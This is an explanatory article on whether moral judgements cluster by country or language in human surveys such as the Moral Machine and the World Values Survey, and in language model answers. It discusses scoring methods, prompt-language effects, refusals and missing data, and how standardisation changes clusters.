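# Cultural clustering of moral judgements in human populations and language models

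## Moral judgements, cultures and language models: the background

Cultural clustering of moral judgements is the tendency of people in some groups of countries to answer moral questions more like one another than like people elsewhere. Social scientists look for such groups in surveys and online experiments. More recently, researchers have asked whether the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show the same groups when the questions are in different languages or about different countries. In this research, a moral judgement is an answer to a question about what is right, acceptable or preferable, whether or not the answer is correct.

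In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked millions of internet users to decide dilemmas such as whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit a child or an old person. Worldwide, users strongly preferred to spare the young, but the preference was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan and much stronger in a group that includes France. According to Prospect, France also ranks fourth of 117 countries for choices that save more lives, and Japan ranks last.

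Countries differ only in how strongly their users prefer to spare the young over the old. Across all countries, users spared young characters more often than old ones by 49 percentage points, or in roughly three cases out of four. Awad and colleagues plot the scores of 87 countries on an axis that runs only from about 40 points to about 60, and at 40 points users still save the young in seven cases out of ten. Some news reports got this wrong. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* reported that Japanese users would spare the old over the young. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* made a similar claim about the whole Eastern group, citing Japan's rank of 103rd out of 117 for sparing the young. That low rank indicates a weak preference for the young rather than a preference for the old.

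If someone puts the same dilemma to a chatbot in Japanese and in French, it may favour the child equally in both languages, favour the child more in French, as the human data would suggest, or differ in a way that matches nothing in the human data. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), an experiment in which models decided whether to launch nuclear weapons, hints at the last possibility. Although the prompt contained no moral vocabulary, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models brought up things like civilian deaths or "moral cost", most often when it reasoned in Japanese and in French (in 80% and 93% of the runs of one scenario). Japan and France are far apart in the car experiment, but here their languages produced similar results. This is only suggestive, because the two experiments posed different questions and the researchers drew up their list of moral words after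 reading the output.

### Country, language and culture

A survey in France samples the country's residents, but a chatbot's answers in French don't correspond to a single country, because people in several countries speak French. Spanish is an official language in Spain, Mexico and most of Central and South America, so a model's answer in Spanish might match any of some twenty national averages. Conversely, speakers of German, French, Italian and Romansh all contribute to a single Swiss average.

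Culture is harder to define. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, treat it as a set of values, norms and beliefs passed from one generation to the next, and they take language to represent it. The philosopher Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, points out that a culture can be defined so broadly that it spans many countries, or so narrowly that Bavaria and South Carolina each have their own. No survey samples a culture directly, so researchers choose countries or languages and hope that these correspond to cultures.

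The choice between country and language matters because studies of models usually have human answers by country and model answers by language, so researchers have to convert one into the other. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) measure how far a model's answers in each language lie from human answers, then average those distances within a country, giving more weight to languages with more speakers there. They acknowledge that their translation software cannot distinguish Spain's Spanish from Mexico's.

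*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political answers, converts in the opposite direction, turning country scores from a values survey into language scores weighted by the number of native speakers. Its world maps colour each country by the result for its main language, so countries with the same main language always have the same colour. The shared colour of Mexico and Argentina, for example, is not evidence that Mexicans and Argentinians agree.

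Vida and colleagues assign each language to the Moral Machine group that contains the most countries where that language is official. This places French in the "Western" group, because of countries such as Belgium and Switzerland, even though France itself is in the "Southern" group. If a model's French answers are compared with the "Western" human average, that average therefore excludes respondents from France.

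### Four instruments

Most of the human evidence comes from four kinds of question. The oldest is the sacrificial dilemma, in which respondents judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice some people to save others. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Variants change the means of saving the five, for instance to pushing a bystander into the train's path.

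The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, replaces the trolley with a self-driving car. Visitors see thirteen accidents per session and click on the outcome they prefer. The site varies nine factors, including the characters' age, number, sex and social status and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It gathered 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, and located visitors by their IP addresses. Visitors were self-selected, and according to Awad and colleagues, those who filled in the optional questionnaire were mostly men, mostly with some college education, and mostly in their twenties and thirties.

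The World Values Survey has questioned national samples since 1981, in waves some years apart. Among other things, respondents say how justifiable they find various acts. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), one of the studies that compare models with the survey, uses responses from 55 countries on 19 such items, including divorce, euthanasia, political violence and cheating on taxes. The Inglehart–Welzel map, also based on the survey, places societies on two axes (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values). Researchers often use it to measure how close cultures are to each other.

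The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how much certain considerations affect their sense of right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered or showed disrespect for authority. It is based on a psychological theory whose five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026).

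Having to choose who dies, rating tax fraud and reporting one's own principles are quite different tasks. Two countries can be close on one and far apart on another, so any claim that moral judgements cluster needs to include the name of the instrument used.

### Where a model's moral regularities could come from

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first adjust its internal numbers until it predicts text from books, newspapers and web pages well. They then tune it with example answers, human ratings and written principles so that it answers questions usefully and declines harmful requests.

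Either stage could teach a model moral regularities. Ordinary writing is full of praise, blame and advice. Vida and colleagues hypothesised that a model's judgements in a given language would resemble those of its speakers, because the model learned from texts in that language. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could identify the moral foundations from a model's internal activity with a simple linear test. This gives some support to the idea that a model can form moral categories from prediction alone, without explicit moral teaching. The same review lists signs of fragility, such as gaps between the principles a model endorses in the abstract and its verdicts on concrete cases.

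Tuning draws on a smaller and more selective body of judgements. In an extreme case, the makers of Delphi, an experimental system for moral questions, trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgements, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. If developers tune a chatbot on material like that, the views of one population may reach users in every language. Japanese training text could thus move a model's Japanese answers towards Japanese opinion, while tuning moves its answers in all languages towards a common standard. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which tested six frontier models in nine languages, treats it as established that models' moral reasoning varies with the language of the prompt, but calls the source of the variation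 unclear.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject often run three claims together:

1. Average moral judgements differ between countries.
2. The differences sort countries into distinct groups.
3. The groups follow region or language.

Each can hold without the next.

The first claim is easy to establish and fairly weak on its own. Large samples from two countries will nearly always differ by some amount, so the size of the difference is what matters. Awad, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), said the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon", but that the degree varied from country to country.

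For the second claim, suppose that countries, ranked by the weight their people give to sparing the young, are evenly spaced, so that they differ but form no groups. A clustering algorithm, which places similar cases together, would still divide them into as many clusters as the analyst requested. The real data may also lack separate groups. Awad and colleagues find that the preference for sparing the young is stronger in more individualist countries, but gradual variation across countries could produce that relation just as well as separate groups could.

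If there are groups, they might reflect wealth, religion or the quality of the courts rather than geography. In the Moral Machine data, France groups with Latin America but Germany does not, and neither region nor language easily explains this.

The same distinctions apply to models. In *Clash of Languages*, the position that models treated as neutral on public transport differed by 1.2 units between two of the prompt languages, in the same direction for all 11 models. On other topics, the gap between these languages was smaller or reversed. The choice of language clearly mattered for public transport, but neither language had a general political lean, although a researcher who asked only about that topic would have concluded that one did.

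### From clusters to relativism

Even if all three claims are true of human beings, it does not follow that right and wrong vary from one group of countries to another. That conclusion needs a further premise, which Pölzler's "relativistic car" reveals.

In Pölzler's example, a car will kill either a boy crossing the street against the signal or an adult crossing with it. Moral universalism holds that a single true morality applies to everyone, whatever they believe. Moral relativism, in the simple version Pölzler uses, holds that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the dominant moral beliefs of the society making it. Suppose most people in culture A believe that the car should kill the boy, and most people in culture B believe that it should kill the adult. The relativist concludes that killing the boy is right for A and wrong for B. The universalist has to say that it is right for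 both or wrong for both, so one culture is mistaken. Both accept the same survey results. Inferring that what is right differs between A and B from the fact that they disagree therefore requires relativism as a further premise, which survey data about A and B cannot supply.

A self-driving car programmed on relativist lines would change its behaviour at borders. For example, it would start to give less weight to youth when it crossed from Russia (in the Western group) into China (in the Eastern). The number of settings it needs depends on which groups count as cultures. Pölzler notes that two settings for age would be enough if the Moral Machine's clusters are the relevant cultures. With smaller units, the car might need dozens or even thousands. Cluster analysis cannot settle which units to use, because the number of groups that best summarises a data set is not obviously the number of moral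 communities.

Pölzler's definition of this relativism depends on what most people in a society believe, but the clusters reflect how strongly each country's average leans. KQED's *should self driving cars have ethics* reports that people everywhere favoured the young on aggregate. With all else equal, a relativist car would therefore spare the child over the old person in both Japan and France. How strongly a country favours the young could change the verdict only where youth competes with something else, such as the boy's illegal crossing.

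Some philosophers use moral diversity as evidence for relativism. They argue that if universalism were true, whole cultures would have to be badly wrong about morality, which seems hard to believe. They say the better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth. Pölzler takes this argument seriously but says relativists must still show that the disagreement is fundamentally moral and does not come from different beliefs about the facts. He says they must also answer those who explain moral error by bias or irrationality, and show that their account is better than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

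The Moral Machine shows why the first of these demands is serious. Participants from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this reflects their experience of lower compliance with rules and weaker punishment. Two people could share every moral principle and still disagree about a jaywalker if they are used to different levels of compliance and punishment. Finding that such disagreements cluster would not help the relativist much, because neighbouring countries share religions, schoolbooks and history, which can spread mistakes as readily as truths.

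Pölzler does not endorse the relativistic car, and finds a relativism with some universal limits most plausible. Under that view, local approval could not make it right for cars always to favour white people. Someone who rejects relativism can still have practical reasons to care about clusters, since people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices offend them. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age, despite the strong public preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who take this position will have to explain it and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they do not say that the commission should have followed the public.

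Likewise, a language model that matches human clusters does not necessarily give good answers. Jin and colleagues treat the Moral Machine responses as a description of what people chose, and state that they are not a guide to how systems should act. A chatbot that gave the child more weight when answering in French than in Japanese would reproduce a human pattern, while one that gave the same answer in both languages would be more predictable but would fit at least one of the two publics less well. Vida and colleagues leave the choice between these approaches to machine ethics.

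## Turning human and model answers into moral profiles

Clustering algorithms work on numbers, so researchers first turn the moral judgements of each country, language or model into a moral profile, a list of numbers in a fixed order. How they do this can create or hide differences that they later interpret as moral ones.

### The average marginal component effect

A Moral Machine visitor who saves a boy crossing on green and sacrifices an old man crossing on red may care about age or about the law, and the click alone does not reveal which. To separate such influences, Awad and colleagues use the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one of its attributes changes, averaged over all its other attributes. Because the website varies the attributes at random, the simplest estimate is a difference between two proportions:

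AMCE = s₁/n₁ − s₀/n₀

For age, n₁ is the number of young groups that visitors saw and s₁ is the number they spared, while n₀ and s₀ are the same counts for old groups. Suppose visitors from one country face 1,000 dilemmas between a young and an old group and spare the young in 745. The AMCE is 745/1,000 − 255/1,000 = 0.49, which is also the worldwide figure. A score of 1 would mean that visitors always spared the young, and −1 that they always spared the old. The score does not distinguish how many people hold a preference from how firmly they hold it. A country could score 0.49 if about three quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every visitor spared the young about three times in four.

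Comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would mix concern for pedestrians with disapproval of jaywalkers, because only pedestrians can cross on red. Awad and colleagues therefore compare the two groups only in dilemmas without traffic signals. The general estimator computes the difference separately at each level of the interfering attribute, then averages the results, giving more weight to more common levels.

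Nine such scores make a profile. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compares models with worldwide human scores. These are about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives, 0.5 for the young, 0.3 to 0.4 for the law-abiding, 0.3 for higher status, 0.2 for the fit, 0.1 each for women and for pedestrians, and even less for staying on course. A country's profile has the same nine scores, computed from the decisions of site visitors from that country.

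Awad and colleagues compute profiles for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, with samples ranging from 101 to 448,125 people. Only two of the thirteen dilemmas in a session test age. If each person in the smallest sample completed one session, that country's age score would be based on 202 decisions, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12. The country scores that Awad and colleagues plot run only from about 0.40 to 0.60, so sampling error alone could put a country with so few respondents almost anywhere in that range.

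The Moral Machine's public website rescales the same data so that, on each factor, the country with the weakest preference of the 117 scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses these scores, which give Japan 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68. Like a low rank, a 0 indicates a weak preference rather than indifference. Rescaling also hides how close the countries' original values were. If the weakest AMCE were 0.40 and the strongest 0.60, a gap of 0.02 between two countries would become 0.1. Standardising the scores before clustering has a similar effect.

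### Survey means, factor scores and moral foundations

World Values Survey respondents rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The usual moral profile built from these ratings is a list of national means. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* averages the ratings for 19 acts by country, then rescales the means to run from −1 to 1, so that 5.5 becomes 0. These means hide disagreement within a country. If half the population rates abortion 1 and the other half rates it 10, the mean is the same as if half choose 5 and half choose 6.

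The Inglehart–Welzel map compresses the survey much further. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, it starts from ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, post-materialism and an index of autonomy. Factor analysis then finds a few weighted sums of these answers that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Each respondent gets two factor scores, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

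To reconstruct the map, the same paper applies principal component analysis to standardised answers, rotates the two main components (PC1 and PC2) so that each indicator counts mainly towards one of them, and rescales the results:

survival to self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country whose respondents average 0.5 on PC1 and −0.4 on PC2 would sit at about (1.29, −0.65), in the self-expressive and traditional part of the map. The two components capture 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out most of it. Only the items on homosexuality and abortion are plainly moral judgements, so two countries can be close together on the map largely because their people are similarly happy, trusting and proud of their nation.

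The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) scores each respondent on six moral foundations. Respondents rate how well 36 statements describe them, from 1 to 5, and the score for each foundation is the mean of its six ratings. Someone who answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the care statements scores 4 for care. A country's profile consists of its respondents' average score on each foundation.

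### Four ways of scoring a model

A language model can take the Moral Machine test much as a visitor does. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, described each crash in words, asked models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", and computed the nine AMCEs from up to 50,000 dilemmas per model. A model's scores summarise one program's choices over many dilemmas, whereas a country's scores summarise the choices of many people, and models can be far more uniform than a population. The GPT-4 versions that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested scored above 0.9 on sparing humans and on sparing more lives, which means they spared the humans, or the larger group, in over 95% of the relevant dilemmas.

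At the other extreme, a model that answers at random has a profile of nine zeros. This profile can be close to the human scores even though the model has no preferences, because most human scores are modest. Vida and colleagues found no significant preferences in the model MPT 30B, yet its typical deviation from the human scores was 0.319, only slightly more than the 0.299 of Gemini 1.0 Pro, the closest model they tested. The deviation of Llama 3 70B, which had strong preferences, was 0.672.

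Forced choice can also produce a preference where the model would otherwise express none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to weigh lives in one country against lives in another for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o always chose it. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no neutral option either, so forced choice at least puts people and models under the same constraint.

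A second method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two contrasting statements. For each country and topic, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* takes pairs such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never", and subtracts the log probability of the "never" version from that of the "always" version. If, after "In the United States abortion is", a model gives "always justifiable" a probability of 0.0004 and "never justifiable" 0.0001, the score is ln(0.0004) − ln(0.0001) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities for another country are 0.0003 and 0.00015, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model associates that country with a less permissive view. The paper averages ten such differences, from five pairs of phrases (including "right" and "wrong") in two sentence templates.

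This score has no natural zero. A phrase may be more probable because it is more common in English, which would raise or lower the score for every country. Comparing two countries cancels out this shift, but comparing a model's average with a survey's does not. That could be one reason why the average scores of all five models in the paper, which were small models such as GPT-2, leaned towards approval, while the survey respondents leaned strongly towards disapproval.

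The third method is to ask the model for a rating. This looks closest to a survey, but the long scales that suit people can work poorly for models. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models could not reliably spread probabilities over ten points, so the researchers changed the ten-point scales and kept the shorter ones where they could.

Finally, researchers can let the model write freely and score the text. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) presented three models with ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, each ending with "What should I do?" Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and their mean rating became the score. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the judges add error. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.575, so they shared only about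 a third of their variance. Jeripity Venkata then subtracts a rescaled survey mean from the judges' score, using attitudes to divorce as the human benchmark for advice on arranged marriage. A 4 from the judges probably does not equal a 4 from the survey, so differences between countries on the judges' own scale are safer to interpret.

### Prompt language and country prompts

A researcher interested in Japan can ask a model a question in Japanese, which changes the prompt language, or name Japan in a prompt written in any language, which is called a country prompt. These methods test different things, because a model might predict Japanese opinion very well when asked about Japan and still give the same answers of its own in every language.

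Country prompts vary. Some ask for a prediction, as in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), where the question begins "How would someone from Andorra answer". Others tell the model to play a person from the country. Jeripity Venkata instead adds a sentence such as "I am from India", which describes the user and may lead the model to adapt its advice to them.

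To separate the effect of prompt language from that of the user's country, a study has to vary them independently. Jeripity Venkata tests English and the local language, each with and without the user's country. With the country held constant, switching from English to the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash about as far towards individualism, while GPT-5.4 did not change significantly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also varies prompt language and national persona independently, for American and Chinese models.

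*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) measured how much prompt language alone changed the answers of an AI system called JEV. On a scale where 0 is JEV's answers as an American and 1 is its answers as a Saudi, its answers without a persona scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Prompting in Arabic was therefore not enough to make JEV answer as it did when playing a Saudi. The result covers only one system and one pair of countries, but it shows why a study of prompt language cannot replace a study of country prompts.

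Other studies tie language and country together on purpose. Ng and Kasneci ask about robots in Japan only in Japanese, because a robot there would work in that language, and they say their results do not isolate the effect of language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) pairs seven languages with thirteen countries, using Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. If a model's answers for these three differ systematically, the country named in the prompt is the likely cause, because the language is the same.

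### What a sample is for a model

A survey sample consists of people, whereas a model's "sample" may consist of repeated runs of one prompt, paraphrases of a question, different orders of the answer options or, in the Moral Machine, different dilemmas. None of these is a population, and they measure different kinds of variation.

The results of repeated runs depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word. Suppose a model gives a probability of 55% to a rating of 4 and 45% to a rating of 7. At temperature zero it answers 4 every time, apart from technical noise, so a thousand answers have no spread and their mean of 4 does not reflect the 45% probability of a 7. If the program instead draws answers according to their probabilities, the mean is about 5.35.

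Vida and colleagues could still compute AMCEs at temperature zero because their 6,500 dilemmas differed from one another. The margins of error on these estimates reflect which dilemmas the model was given and do not measure disagreement between people. A single survey question at temperature zero would produce no variation to analyse.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows how much this setting can matter. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models, rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the squared differences from national means. Between human populations, this distance ranges from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). When Mistral 7B gave reasons before answering, its distance from the American data was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with the most probable words.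 The change in setting moved the same model from about as close to Americans as another Western country is to further away than Iranians are from Germans.

Randomly sampling a model's answers, however, doesn't make them equivalent to answers from many different people. Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent and checked whether answers went together as they do in people. For instance, people who support a stronger role for religion may also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. On a measure of how much these patterns differ, human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while Mistral was 1.62 from the Americans, even in the set-up where its average answers matched theirs best.

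Many models' answers also vary too little to resemble a population's. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's verdicts on everyday conflicts vary when it is given the same text again, where 0 means no variation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a mean of 2.00 for care on the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with a standard error of exactly zero. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) drew 2,000 simulated respondents for each prompt, but many of them fell on the same points of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

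### Refusals, invalid answers and "don't know"

Models sometimes decline to choose who should die, or reply in a form that the analyst's program cannot read. Takemoto excluded these replies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave valid answers to about 95% of the dilemmas, and the smallest Llama 2 model to about 80%. A larger Llama 2 model gave almost no valid answers, so it has no profile.

Missing answers to 20% of dilemmas can change a model's AMCE substantially. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 age dilemmas and spares the young in 560 of them. Its AMCE is 0.40. The figure for all 1,000 dilemmas would be 0.52 if the model would have spared the young in all 200 missing cases, and 0.12 if it would have spared the old in all of them. Leaving out the missing cases is harmless only if they resemble the others, and they would not if the model refused mainly when children were involved.

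Gaps in the data can also differ by language. Vida and colleagues classed a whole session of thirteen dilemmas as invalid if a single answer failed. Under this rule, random failures in just 4% of answers would invalidate about 41% of sessions. They found 38% of sessions invalid in Arabic, 30% in Korean and in Portuguese, and 1% in English. Some failures were refusals, but in Korean and Chinese the models often just wrote the number in the local script. Vida and colleagues dropped five models, and for two others they had too few valid answers to place every language. An Arabic profile may therefore look unusual partly because of which sessions were valid.

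People leave gaps too, and how researchers handle them can distort the human profiles they judge models against. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* replaced "don't know", "no answer" and other missing responses on the 1-to-10 items with zero before averaging. The stated aim was to keep non-responses from artificially influencing the averages. A zero adds nothing to the sum of the answers, but non-respondents still count in the divisor. Because zero is below the lowest possible answer, this method records people without an opinion as stricter than the strictest respondent.

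If 80 of 100 respondents give ratings that average 5 and the other 20 say "don't know", the mean of the actual answers is 400/80 = 5, but counting each "don't know" as zero lowers it to 400/100 = 4. On the scale from −1 to 1, the country's score drops from −0.11 to −0.33. In general, the recoded mean equals the mean of the actual answers multiplied by the share of people who answered, so the most permissive countries drop the most. With 20% missing, a mean of 9 falls by 1.8 points and a mean of 2 by only 0.4.

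This mainly harms comparisons when non-response differs between countries, and it can differ widely. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI, found that the share of people who chose "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. If the actual answers in two countries both averaged 5, those rates would produce recoded means of 4.67 and 3.58, or −0.18 and −0.43 after rescaling. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from people who gave no opinion, and is almost as large as the standard deviation of the paper's survey scores, about 0.27. If one country has more non-response on all 19 items, its whole profile moves in the same direction, and a clustering algorithm could group countries by how willing their respondents were to answer.

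The paper also lists "not asked in survey" among the codes converted to zero. If interviewers in a country never asked about an act, that country's mean would be 0, which becomes −1.22 after rescaling, below the scale's intended minimum of −1.

Leaving non-answers out of the average, as *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* does with refusals, avoids this problem but can still bias the result. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, older people, women and people with less education were more likely to answer none of the questions on military AI, so averaging the remaining answers gives those groups too little weight. Reporting the share of missing answers next to each mean would let readers judge how large this bias could be.

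### How far the wording matters

Takemoto and Vida and colleagues both gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5 and came to opposite conclusions on one of the most basic preferences, saving more lives. Their methods differed in several ways:

| | Takemoto | Vida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Say which case is "better for autonomous driving" | "You are a self-driving car"; choose a scenario |
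| Description of the crash | New, more detailed English text | The Moral Machine's own text, in ten languages |
| Answer | "Case 1" or "Case 2" | Only "1" or "2" |
| Temperature | Default | Zero |
| Dilemmas | 50,000 | 6,500, in conversations of thirteen |
| GPT-3.5's preference | Spare more lives | Spare fewer lives |

Vida and colleagues suspect that the word "better" prompted GPT-3.5 to look for the morally superior outcome, but they did not test this. The model version may also have mattered, since bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-3.5's AMCE for sparing the law-abiding fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about 0 in later ones.

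A model's score may also reflect a misreading of the dilemma. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller group, it often replied that fewer people would die, which was false. Its negative score on the number of lives therefore came at least partly from misreading the dilemma. In Vida and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 70B preferred fewer lives to more, pets to humans, low status to high and passengers to pedestrians, reversing the human preference each time. It would produce this pattern if it answered with the number of the group it wanted to save when that number stood for the group that would die. Nobody has tested this explanation, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto, using Takemoto's wording, found that the same model preferred to save more lives. Studies therefore disagree about Llama 3 70B as well as GPT-3.5.

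Later work has found similar problems when models newer than GPT-3.5 answer value surveys. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five leading models from 2024 and early 2025, changing only the direction of the scale or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

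Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared how different changes to a question affect models' answers at temperature zero. Their consistency score is the share of a question's variants that receive the most common answer. On questions about values and opinions, four families of models averaged 0.888 when only the phrasing changed and 0.328 when the order of the options changed. Consistency on factual questions with one right answer also fell to 0.485 under reordering. Much of this instability therefore has nothing to do with values.

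Newer models appear to handle paraphrases well. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The order of options still affects verdicts in some recent tests. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order changed a base model's verdict on 14.3% of morally ambiguous scenarios. The problem can be worse with numbered scales, because a model may associate a high number with strong agreement regardless of the text beside it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), reversing the answers but leaving the numbers in place usually changed the direction of the measured effect of training on opinionated text.

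The order of the options affects people less than it affects models, at least in the Moral Machine, where Awad and colleagues obtained similar AMCEs whether a group appeared on the left or the right of the screen. A difference between a model's French and Japanese answers therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between its French answers before and after the options are reversed.

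Some researchers average over the variants. *Measuring the Machine* uses 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, after finding that even capitalizing "God" could change the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reverses the scale in half of its runs. For a small model playing American-style liberals, the mean was 0.48 in one order and 0.26 in the other, so averaging gives 0.37, which matches neither result. Averaging removes a bias towards one end of the list, but it cannot show that the model has a settled view.

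A stable answer does not establish a moral profile. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, extra training cut the share of a model's verdicts that changed with option order from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the model was given each side's own account of a conflict, it still agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before the training.

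## How profiles are clustered and how clusters are tested

A country's profile can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per score (nine for the Moral Machine). Cluster analysis divides these points into groups. The analyst decides whether to standardise the scores, how to measure the distance between profiles, which algorithm forms the groups and how many groups to keep, and then tests the result. Different choices can put the same country in a different cluster. Awad and colleagues standardised the scores of 130 countries, used straight-line distances, merged countries using Ward's method and kept three clusters.

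The best choice of clustering method depends on the purpose. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, distinguishes "realist" aims, where clusters should correspond to a real structure, from "constructive" aims, where researchers divide data for practical reasons. A carmaker who wants to offer three ethical settings has a constructive aim and needs only groups of fairly similar countries. Someone who claims that humanity has three moral cultures has a realist aim and should be able to show that few countries fall between the groups. Many popular algorithms favour similarity within groups and put little weight on gaps between them, so they suit the carmaker better.

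### Standardising the scores

Some scores vary much more across countries than others. To give them equal influence, analysts often replace each one by its standardised score (z-score), which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Four invented countries show how much this can matter.

| Country | Sparing the young | Sparing the lawful | Young (z) | Lawful (z) |
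|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.26 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.33 | −1.26 | 1.00 |

Before standardising, the straight-line distance from A to B is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 and from A to C is 0.12, so A pairs with B, and C pairs with D. After standardising, A is 2.10 from B and 1.90 from C, so A pairs with C, and B pairs with D.

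The pairs change because the lawful scores have a standard deviation of only 0.015, so a difference of 0.03 becomes two standard deviations. This difference, which now determines the clusters, amounts to 1.5 percentage points in users' actual choices. Users in A and C spare the lawful pedestrians in 65% of dilemmas, and users in B and D spare them in 66.5%.

Standardised scores measure only how a country differs from the sample average, so countries that prefer the same side can land in different clusters. A country with a negative z-score, like one with a low rank, can still have a clear preference. All four countries, for example, favour both the young and the lawful.

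Clusters also depend on which other countries are in the sample. Suppose the analyst adds a fifth country, E, with scores of 0.52 and 0.10. The standard deviation of the lawful scores rises to 0.087, which shrinks the standardised difference between A and B. A is now 0.79 from B and 2.12 from C, so the original pairs return, although the scores of A, B, C and D haven't changed. Studies of models are especially prone to this problem when they cover only a few languages.

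Analysts have to standardise scores that come in different units, or do something similar. But AMCEs are all differences in probability, and Awad and colleagues say they can be compared with one another, so standardising them is a choice about how much each factor should count. Across countries, the scores for sparing humans over pets range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and those for staying on course from about 0 to 0.09. Without standardising, the largest squared difference between countries on pets would be about twenty times the largest on staying on course, and attitudes to pets would dominate the clusters.

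Standardising removes this imbalance but magnifies noise in the scores that hardly vary. If each of the 101 people in the smallest national sample completed one session, that country's score for staying on course would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05. This interval is wider than the whole range of country scores.

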